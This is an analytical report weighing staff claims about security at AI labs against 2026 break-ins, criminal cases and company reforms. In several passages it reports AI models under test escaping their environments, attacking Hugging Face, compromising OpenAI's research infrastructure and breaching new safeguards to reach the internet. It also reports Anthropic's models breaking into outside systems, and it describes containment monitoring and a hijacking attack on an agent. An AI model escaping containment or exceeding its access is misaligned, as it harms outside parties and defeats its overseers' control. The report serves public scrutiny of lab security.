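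The two people at the centre of the Times investigation still worked at OpenAI. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

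Frenkel and colleagues viewed messages that set out the employees' concerns, so there is little doubt that the employees raised them. The reporters do not say clearly whether they also saw the executives' answer or only heard about it. The claim that OpenAI took no further measures comes from the employees, who may not have known about every measure.

Reporters also saw messages in which staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said managers dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

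OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had internal channels for reporting safety problems and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also said it had slowed part of its AI work and was tightening the security of its research and tests. He did not dispute the emails in any of the remarks the Times attributes to him.

OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments, which gives the employees' warning some support. Better monitoring might have caught this sooner, although the story does not show that it would have. The warning was mainly about what a model might do during a test. The Times says the monitoring was partly meant "to secure the models", which could include protecting them from thieves, but nothing else in its account of the emails concerns theft. The emails are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI's executives weighed delay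 against risk than of who could copy model weights. The executives' reported answer resembles what Saunders and DePue said about OpenAI's reluctance to slow down.

The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The lawsuit gives readers some reason to be careful about the paper's choice of emphasis, but it doesn't change what the employees wrote in their emails.

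### Accounts about other companies

Gladstone also conducted the main interviews that reached beyond OpenAI. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading labs. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not link any problem to a particular lab, so its findings may describe all of these companies or only one.

Jeremie Harris gave the example of staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. Gladstone had also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. A terabyte-sized model would not run on a laptop, so these people were probably using small models or connecting to a remote server. Remote work is a risk if a stolen laptop gives access to the company's systems, but it does not mean staff were carrying around the weights of a leading model.

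A security official at one lab reportedly told an AI worker that Chinese theft was not a concern because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The Harris brothers objected that a spy has no reason to show off what he has stolen. If the official did argue this, it was poor reasoning from someone whose job was security. But the newspaper heard the story from Edouard Harris, who had heard it from an insider describing a conversation with the official, so the official may have said something more careful.

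Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. An unnamed person close to American lawmakers who had visited DeepMind in 2023 gave the newspaper a more favourable view of the company, saying its team seemed more focused on research security than academics were. Academics are a low standard for comparison, and the lawmakers were there as guests. A former senior intelligence official told Harris and Harris that unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. He was speaking about secrets, not weights, and Harris and Harris do not say that he had worked for Google.

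Unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's staff training described its precautions to The Wall Street Journal, in a story Mint republished as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI warned employees about spies who might befriend them at a playground, listen to them in a café or try to seduce them. It told them not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners were working for someone else. Employees at Anthropic and Google received similar warnings. Such training addresses some of the careless habits Aschenbrenner complained about, such as talking at parties, but staff may not follow it. It also doesn't limit what an employee who has decided to steal can copy.

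In these interviews, no unnamed employee complained specifically about Anthropic, Meta or xAI. But Jacob Coxon, speaking under his own name on a podcast, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and criticised the industry's minimal vetting of staff, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV reports no evidence for the figure. Coxon had also told Axios that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about China. He may think both that the spies are real and that companies use them as an excuse to race. In any case, his percentage is less useful than an unnamed employee's description of a specific flaw.

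### How many people are speaking?

Reuters attributed different points to groups of five, three and two people, and did not always say whether the smaller groups belonged to the five, so its story could have had anywhere from five to 13 sources. The Times's two employees and Gladstone's researcher could also be among the five. Some overlap would not be surprising, because former colleagues tend to know each other and reporters often call people who have talked before.

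Even if the five sources are different people, they may all be relying on one person's observation. If one engineer noticed that the monorepo was open to everyone and told four friends, all five could truthfully call themselves familiar with the matter. Reuters does not say which of its sources had used the monorepo or attended the meetings with leaders, or whether the five had left OpenAI. It uses the phrase "former employees" only for an unspecified number of people who were not surprised when the company found a recording device in a conference room.

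The reporters probably know more than they printed. The Times says that information from an anonymous source must be newsworthy and credible, and its reporters could ask the two employees what they had seen for themselves. Readers cannot find out whether a source holds OpenAI shares, works for a competitor or left after a quarrel. A source with a grudge may still be right about the monorepo, but the grudge would be more of a reason to doubt a judgement, such as the view that management did not care enough.

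Unnamed sources have been right about OpenAI's security before. Two of them told the Times about the 2023 break-in and said that executives had informed the board. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed both points in the same story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

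## Break-ins and criminal cases that test the accounts

In 2026, some evidence about the labs' security came from sources other than staff. Two security firms broke into OpenAI and Anthropic and reported the break-ins to the companies, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. None of these cases is known to have involved model weights, so they test what staff said about code and documents better than they test Saunders's claim about GPT-4.

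### Hacktron and OpenAI's shared code

In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into the monorepo, the shared code store that Reuters' sources had complained about. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws and protects them legally while they test. According to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, they began on 23 July with a weakness in software from an outside supplier. Their first attempts, with help from one of Anthropic's Claude models, failed. Anthropic released a newer model that evening, and by the next day the researchers had found a way in.

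The main facts are not in dispute. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems, and it paid the researchers $6,500. The fix came within 14 hours of their report, according to *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* (Tom's Hardware). To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept the change. They said they then stopped and did not study or download any source code.

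The award is far smaller than the $100 million that Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese lab offering an OpenAI employee, but bounty programmes usually set awards by the type of flaw, not by what a spy agency would pay for it.

Reuters' sources had said outsiders could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Three people reached the company's code in about two days, which fits that description well. They were specialists with a capable AI model to help them, but a foreign intelligence service also has specialists. The case is weaker evidence about 2023, when Saunders could have taken GPT-4, because the supplier's software and OpenAI's systems may have changed a good deal since then.

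The break-in gives weaker support to the complaint that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, because the researchers did not look. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo contains important software and algorithmic material that helps power the company's AI. OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo contains no critical details of its models. Both can be right, depending on what counts as critical. The Journal agrees with OpenAI that the monorepo probably does not hold the model weights.

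Saunders's claim was about insiders. An outsider who controls an engineer's account is in nearly the same position, so Hacktron could have tested whether such an account led to the weights. That test would have gone well beyond what a responsible tester should do, and the researchers did not report attempting it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's Slack

Cathedral Systems, whose founders had worked in DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, broke into Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in through an outside supplier's business software in under 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

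Anthropic confirmed the break-in but described it more narrowly. It said Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and exposed contact information and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not access source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

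In its quoted remarks, Anthropic does not address Cathedral's claim that the Slack channels included discussions of sensitive model details.

Each company has something to gain from its version of events. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US government and has signed contracts with at least three federal agencies, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising. Cathedral's board includes Marc Andreessen, the investor whose remark about China's "nightly downloads" Aschenbrenner quoted. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would like the incident to look small.

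Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. If the accusation is fair, Cathedral's report is an incomplete account of what it reached, and Anthropic must rely on its own records to establish what Cathedral did not touch. Those records may be very good, but nobody outside the company has published a check of them.

The case shows that an outsider could read staff messages at a second frontier lab, which makes it harder to treat the complaints about OpenAI's Slack as one company's problem. It doesn't show that Anthropic put speed ahead of security, the charge Saunders and DePue made against the whole industry, because a flaw in purchased software can expose a careful company too. An unnamed administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable,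 but it isn't evidence that China has done so.

### The OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to use the room or attend the meetings there.

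Investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, the day of his arrest. The company says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

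Their later filings contain much broader allegations, which no court has tested at trial:

- He had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop and had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, at least one of them between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.
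- Many recordings involved "what may be trade secrets". He made transcripts with AI and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.
- He was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

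His lawyers say he is an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and that the government has produced no evidence that he was working for Saudi intelligence.

Prosecutors nearly agreed with the second point in November, when they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused him bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case did not, for the moment, involve a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That need not contradict the earlier statement, because theft of trade secrets requires proof of what the person meant to do with them. *Ex-OpenAI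 engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

If the allegations are true, they support the complaint that information was too widely available inside OpenAI. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. They say he also asked for internal background, such as Slack messages, on a Saudi ministry's visit to OpenAI's offices. It is hard to see why an engineer would need this for his work. Loose permissions are riskier when an AI assistant can search everything its user is allowed to read, because the user no longer has to know where to look.

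The case is also mixed evidence of how well OpenAI detects insider threats. Its staff found the device about two days after it was apparently installed. But if Alfozan recorded meetings for three weeks in September, as prosecutors say, he did so for some time before anyone noticed.

A microphone could have captured a researcher explaining a training method, but not the weights themselves. That would be similar to the overheard phone call that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned about. However, most of the subjects prosecutors describe in detail are business deals and dealings with governments.

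### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case is the only one of these in which a jury has found that an employee stole from an AI company. Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on technology for the data centres where it trains and runs its AI models. He copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and their evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages.

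The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The files could help someone build machines for training models. No description of the stolen files includes model weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, he had an intern use his identification card so he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

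A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had thrown out part of the verdict. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended", when he copied the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The Reuters story that NDTV carried in November still described the conviction as being for theft "on behalf of China", which leaves out the August ruling.

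On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

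The case strongly supports the general warning that one employee can carry valuable secrets out of a large AI company. Google had given Ding access to confidential information for his work, so he did not need to break in. He copied files for almost a year and downloaded them seven months later, and Google did not stop him either time.

The case is much weaker evidence of whether Ding could have taken a model. RAND proposed a monthly output limit for each researcher that is far too small for a set of weights, but two thousand pages of documents would probably fit within it. Controls strict enough to protect the weights might therefore not have stopped Ding, so his success does not show that Google's weights were poorly protected.

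### Incidents that resemble model theft

In July 2026 OpenAI said that an AI system it was testing had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This was a failure to contain a running model, which is a different problem from staff copying the weights.

Fortune (2026) reported another incident, in which a group of Discord users, one of them linked to an outside supplier of Anthropic, got access to the company's restricted Mythos model on the day of its debut. Someone who can only use a model on its maker's servers does not have its weights, though unauthorised use is still serious when the model is good at finding software flaws.

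### Why the lack of a known weight theft proves little

OpenAI and Anthropic have ruled out the loss of weights in the Alfozan and Cathedral cases. They are best placed to know, but they would also suffer most from admitting a loss. Even if they are right, publicly known cases are a poor sample of the thefts that might have happened.

These cases came to light in ways that a careful theft of weights might not. Hacktron and Cathedral told the companies what they had done. The recorder at OpenAI was behind a television, where somebody could find it. Ding cited his experience with Google's computing platform to promote a startup. A state that copied a model and used it quietly would leave fewer clues. A lab that discovered the theft might also keep it secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in.

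The lack of news about a theft should change anyone's mind only a little if thefts are unlikely to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a thief has taken a closed model's weights. If such a theft has only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to about 18 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent, and if it is 90 per cent, to about 2 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the pattern holds for other starting figures.

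How likely a theft is to be discovered depends on the thief. The low figure is more realistic for a state, because RAND's experts said such attacks rarely become public. The high figure is better for someone who wanted to give a model away, since anyone online could see Meta's Llama leak. The lack of news is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has published GPT-4's weights, but it does little to rule out a secret theft.

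The table compares the main staff claims with these events. "Supported" means a confirmed event showed the weakness staff described, and "partly supported" means the event showed only part of that weakness or showed it at a different company.

| Staff claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | No case is known to have involved weights | Untested |
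| Any OpenAI employee could have taken weights off the servers undetected (former researcher, to Gladstone) | No case is known to have involved weights | Untested |
| Outsiders could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily (Reuters' sources) | Hacktron reached the monorepo; a hacker read staff discussions in 2023 | Supported |
| Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects (Reuters' sources) | Hacktron reached the code but said it did not study it | Partly supported |
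| Employees could carry valuable secrets out of a lab (Aschenbrenner) | Ding did so at Google; the allegations against Alfozan are unproven | Partly supported |
| Chinese spies are probably inside OpenAI and Anthropic (Coxon) | No case has identified one at either company | Untested |
| OpenAI did not properly monitor new models during tests (two employees, in emails) | A system under test escaped and attacked Hugging Face | Partly supported |
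| AI companies in general put speed ahead of security (Saunders, DePue) | The break-ins revealed weaknesses but not why the companies had them | Untested |

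## What the companies say they have changed

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and Aschenbrenner two months later, so neither saw from inside what the company did next. OpenAI has since announced many security measures, and in 2026 Anthropic described a large security effort. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

On 3 May 2024, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI proposed six measures to complement existing security controls. The first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, was trusted computing, which relies on the kind of protective hardware that Nevo said that year was not quite ready. These were proposals for the industry, and they are little evidence of what OpenAI had already done.

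OpenAI described its defences a month later, in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024), these included several layers of control around the weights and role-based access control, which ties each person's permissions to their job. Such controls limit both insiders and hackers who take over an employee's account.

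These controls are the most relevant to Saunders's claim, but OpenAI described them as its current arrangements and did not say they were new. Both OpenAI's description and his claim could be true, since he spoke of engineers getting past controls that already existed.

OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The Star reported that its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency who also joined OpenAI's board. The committee partly addresses the complaint that leaders received warnings and did not act on them, since it gives some directors a formal duty to deal with warnings, but it does not itself prevent anyone from copying the weights. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face attack. In that role, the committee could ask how many people can copy the weights, but OpenAI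 has published no figure.

Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's chief information security officer in October 2024. His appointment addresses the charge that security was not a priority, but the company could still overrule him.

OpenAI reported two changes that respond directly to what Reuters' sources said. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the sources agreed. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. NDTV gives no date for either change. Restricting access limits both insiders and outsiders, while reviewing tools mainly hinders outsiders, although it may also uncover a flaw that an employee could exploit. The source's agreement is the nearest thing to an outside check on the access restrictions, but it does not establish how many people lost access.

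In March 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it had raised the top award in its bug bounty programme from $20,000 to $100,000. That December, it mentioned "insider-risk programs" among its defences, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Such programs address Saunders's concern more directly than a bounty does, but the term could mean anything from an annual training video to close monitoring of everyone who handles weights.

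In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The testers combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. This shows that OpenAI can let outsiders probe its systems and publish some of the results, but attacking a product open to customers did not test whether an employee could take the weights.

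### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's largest changes came in summer 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. The models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

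In August, according to one Reuters source, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports instead that the company asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time" to find and fix weaknesses. Both probably refer to the same effort. Neither report gives its length, and a few days of extra work would be a much smaller commitment than a reassignment lasting months.

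In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI published figures for a "code red" security sprint, which may be the same effort. It said that more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. This shows that OpenAI can fix problems quickly when it makes them a priority, and that at least 53 such issues were open when the sprint began. OpenAI did not say how many of them could have helped someone steal weights.

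OpenAI now looks for the kind of problem Saunders described. It uses AI models to find excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, and to make the first assessment of almost all security alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Removing unneeded permissions limits what both insiders and outsiders can access.

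Other measures were meant to contain models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. This addresses the complaint of the two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had restructured its research systems to cut entire computing clusters off from the internet. If that barrier also applies to staff, it blocks one obvious way to send out a terabyte of weights, though an administrator who can change the network settings might get round it.

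OpenAI tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to escape. Frenkel and colleagues reported that in September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, its latest model broke through new safeguards and reached the internet. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. The failure does not show that the changes OpenAI made afterwards are ineffective.

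On 2 November, the day before Reuters published its story about staff warnings, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". It planned to bring in Cathedral Systems, the firm that had broken into Anthropic that autumn, to test its defences alongside its own teams. Reuters had already asked OpenAI for comment, which may have influenced the timing, but the company could hardly have arranged the whole partnership in response.

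At the same time, OpenAI raised its bounties again, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses for an exceptional finding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI had not always treated researchers well under the earlier programme. Frenkel and colleagues reported that Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths to demonstrate a weakness, though he later apologised. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI. The team received $500. OpenAI said it would top up awards from the previous 30 days, but it had paid both Hacktron and Wardle's team before that period.

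### Anthropic's effort

Anthropic described its changes on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

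This push began in early April. Anthropic said it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic discovered more than three months later that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the push was not a response to those incidents.

Two of the results directly affect the security of the weights. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place rather than being requested for a particular job, and cutting it limits both insiders and outsiders. Anthropic gave no numbers, and some people who lost standing access may still be able to get access on request. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic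 by default.

The reduction addresses Nevo's general worry that hundreds of people had access to model weights even at careful labs, not a particular accusation against Anthropic. No former employee of the company had publicly made a claim like Saunders's about its weights.

Anthropic said it planned to have the nonprofit METR independently review the incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggested that its own systems would have caught those incidents, the earliest of which had gone undetected for about three months. The incidents took place in outside test environments, so neither the planned review nor the criticism directly concerns the protection of the weights. Cathedral's later break-in did test Anthropic's own systems, though Anthropic said the break-in did not reach the weights.

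### Complaints answered and outside checks

In the table, "both" means a measure limits insiders and outsiders. An outside check means that someone independent of the company tested or confirmed the measure and that something about the result is public.

| Measure | Complaint it answers | Whom it limits | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's layered access controls, described in June 2024 | Engineers could bypass access controls | Both | None published |
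| OpenAI's safety committee and new security chief, 2024 | Leaders neglected security | Neither directly | None published |
| OpenAI's restrictions on sensitive work, undated | Too many staff could see research and code | Both | One Reuters source agreed that it happened |
| OpenAI's regular reviews of internal tools, undated | Nobody regularly reviewed these tools | Mainly outsiders | None published |
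| OpenAI's insider-risk programmes, mentioned in 2025 | Staff could steal models or secrets | Insiders | None published |
| OpenAI's larger bounties, 2025 and 2026 | Outsiders could get in easily | Outsiders | Researchers report individual flaws |
| OpenAI's code red sprint, 2026 | Speed came before security | Both | None published |
| OpenAI's isolated clusters and monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI did not properly monitor models in tests | Mainly models, perhaps insiders | None published for the current design |
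| OpenAI's sprint with Cathedral, announced in November 2026 | Outsiders could get in easily | Probably both | Planned |
| Anthropic's account reductions and traffic blocks, from April 2026 | No specific staff claim | Both | None published |

OpenAI brought in outside organizations after the Hugging Face attack. The security firm CrowdStrike helped confirm what OpenAI's models had done on the company's own network and elsewhere, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. All three were investigating one incident, and none has published a test of whether an engineer could copy the model weights.

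### The companies' best defence

OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. A company under constant attack will suffer some break-ins even if its security is good, and outsiders rarely hear about the attacks it stops, so a list of incidents can make it look more careless than it is.

The companies' need to keep their defences secret also limits how fully they can answer accusations. But a company could let an auditor count how many people can copy the weights, then publish only the total. OpenAI's work with CrowdStrike and the government testers shows it can give outsiders confidential access.

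The strongest argument is that security should grow with a model's capabilities. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI reported that scores on hacking exercises rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for a newer model in November. Anyone who stole the later model would have had a much better hacking tool. Controls that would be reckless for a model in 2026 might have been reasonable for GPT-4 in 2023, when even Aschenbrenner thought that stealing it would not help China much.

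That argument is persuasive about how much harm a theft of GPT-4 would have done, but less persuasive as a defence of waiting, because strong security takes years to build. RAND warned in 2024 that if models improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investment "starting today". Whether OpenAI began early enough depends on what security it was building for later models in 2023 and 2024, and its public statements from those years are too general to determine that.

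### Does reform prove the complaint right?

A company might tighten security because its staff were right, because its models have become more valuable, or because investors and senators are watching, so the change alone does not prove the staff right. Similarly, US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, partly because allowing it would discourage repairs.

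A general announcement of security reforms reveals little about whether a company's earlier controls were weak. Suppose someone thinks OpenAI's access controls in 2023 were equally likely to have been weak or sound. If a company with weak controls had a 95 per cent chance of announcing reforms by 2026, and one with sound controls had an 80 per cent chance, an announcement would raise the estimated probability that the controls were weak from 50 to only 54 per cent. A repair that makes sense mainly if the alleged flaw existed is much stronger evidence. If the chances of making such a repair were 60 per cent with weak controls and 10 per cent with sound ones, the estimate would rise to 86 per cent.

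A reform would confirm Saunders's claim only if it addressed the weakness he meant. The best evidence would be a dated internal record of the flaw from 2023, with permission logs showing how many accounts could have used it and a note of when it was fixed. OpenAI has published nothing like this. It has come close to admitting that it once did not regularly review its internal tools, but that supports a different complaint. Anthropic's cuts imply that before April 2026 more accounts had standing access than the company later thought wise, but not that the earlier number was negligent.

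### Does reform make the complaint obsolete?

The companies' announcements do not establish this either, because a measure may fail in use or apply only to some systems. During its code red sprint, OpenAI found that some fixes its engineers had approved were not yet running on all its machines. Twenty-one months after Stuckey arrived, Hacktron broke in, and one of Hacktron's researchers told the Times that OpenAI still appeared to have the security practices of a start-up.

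An outside tester with an ordinary engineer's account could try to move a dummy file, stored with the weights, out of the company. The tester would need to try again some months later, because permissions tend to expand again as projects change. The company could publish the results and the number of accounts with the same permissions without giving thieves much help. If both attempts failed and only a few dozen people could copy the weights, Saunders's description would no longer fit the company.

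The test of his complaint about priorities is whether managers now accept delay for the sake of security. OpenAI paused some training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, while Anthropic stopped most work on new features. Both gave up speed in a competitive market, which DePue had said AI leaders could not do. But OpenAI acted after a public failure and mainly to keep its models under control, so it is less clear that it would accept the same delay to stop an employee from copying a model.

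Even a successful reform would not show whether someone copied GPT-4's weights while the weakness existed. Better access controls in 2026 cannot recover a copy made in 2023, and OpenAI could look for signs of copying only if it kept the access logs from that time.

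## How credible the accounts are

No break-in, prosecution or reform has settled whether hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4 in 2023. For now, belief in that claim depends on how far one trusts the people who made it. Six tests help to judge them:

- Direct knowledge: did the speaker see the weakness, or only hear about it?
- Specificity: did the speaker give dates, numbers or names that somebody could check?
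- Cost of lying: what would the speaker lose if someone exposed a false statement?
- Motive: does the speaker have a reason to exaggerate?
- Corroboration: does a document, an event or an admission support the account without relying on the speaker?
- Independence: did the speaker learn about the problem separately from the other people who describe it?

In the table, "good" always means a reason to believe the account, so "good" for motive means the source had little reason to exaggerate. The column on open letters covers *A Right to Warn*, because the published passages of the 2026 letter on pacing AI development contain no claim about theft.

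| Test | Saunders | Aschenbrenner | Open letters | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | Fair: he knew his own access but had to infer that of hundreds of others | Fair: he saw OpenAI from inside but also wrote about other labs and China | Unclear: no signatory says what he or she saw | Mixed: two employees wrote the emails the Times saw; Reuters does not say what its five sources witnessed |
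| Specificity | Fair: he named a model and a rough number of people, but no date or flaw | Poor on flaws, good on his dismissal | Poor: the letter describes no weakness | Good: they described a shared code store, unreviewed tools and two flaws |
| Cost of lying | Good: he spoke under oath | Fair: OpenAI holds records that could contradict him | Poor: the letter says little that anyone could prove false | Poor in public, though reporters know who they are |
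| Motive | Fair: he wanted regulation | Poor: OpenAI had dismissed him, and he was starting a fund | Fair: they wanted freedom to speak | Unclear: readers cannot check |
| Corroboration | Poor: one similar account, possibly his own | Fair: OpenAI confirms that he raised concerns, and a hacker did take secrets | Poor: there is little to corroborate | Good on code access, poor on weights |
| Independence | Poor: he shared a team with Aschenbrenner and Leike | Poor, for the same reason | Poor: they wrote it together, and Saunders signed | Unclear: the groups may overlap |

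The most detailed accounts come from people who risk the least if they are wrong. The one witness who testified under oath gave almost no detail, and no named source has yet described a specific flaw in how the weights are protected.

### The case for doubt

Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike, the three named people who criticised OpenAI's security most directly, all worked on alignment. Kokotajlo worked on governance. None of them is known to have run the company's access controls. An alignment researcher may find that he can open a file but not know that opening it sets off an alarm, that the file is an obsolete copy, or that the security team planted it as bait.

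Several of the former employees also left unhappy. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, and Saunders told the Senate that he had resigned because he "lost faith" in the company's ability to make responsible decisions about AGI. Someone who has lost faith in a company will tend to remember careless episodes better than the weeks when the controls worked.

In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders also asks the senators for outside testing before and after a model's release, an independent oversight body and legal protection for whistleblowers. His account of hundreds of people who could steal GPT-4 helps the case for all three, because it makes the company sound unfit to supervise itself.

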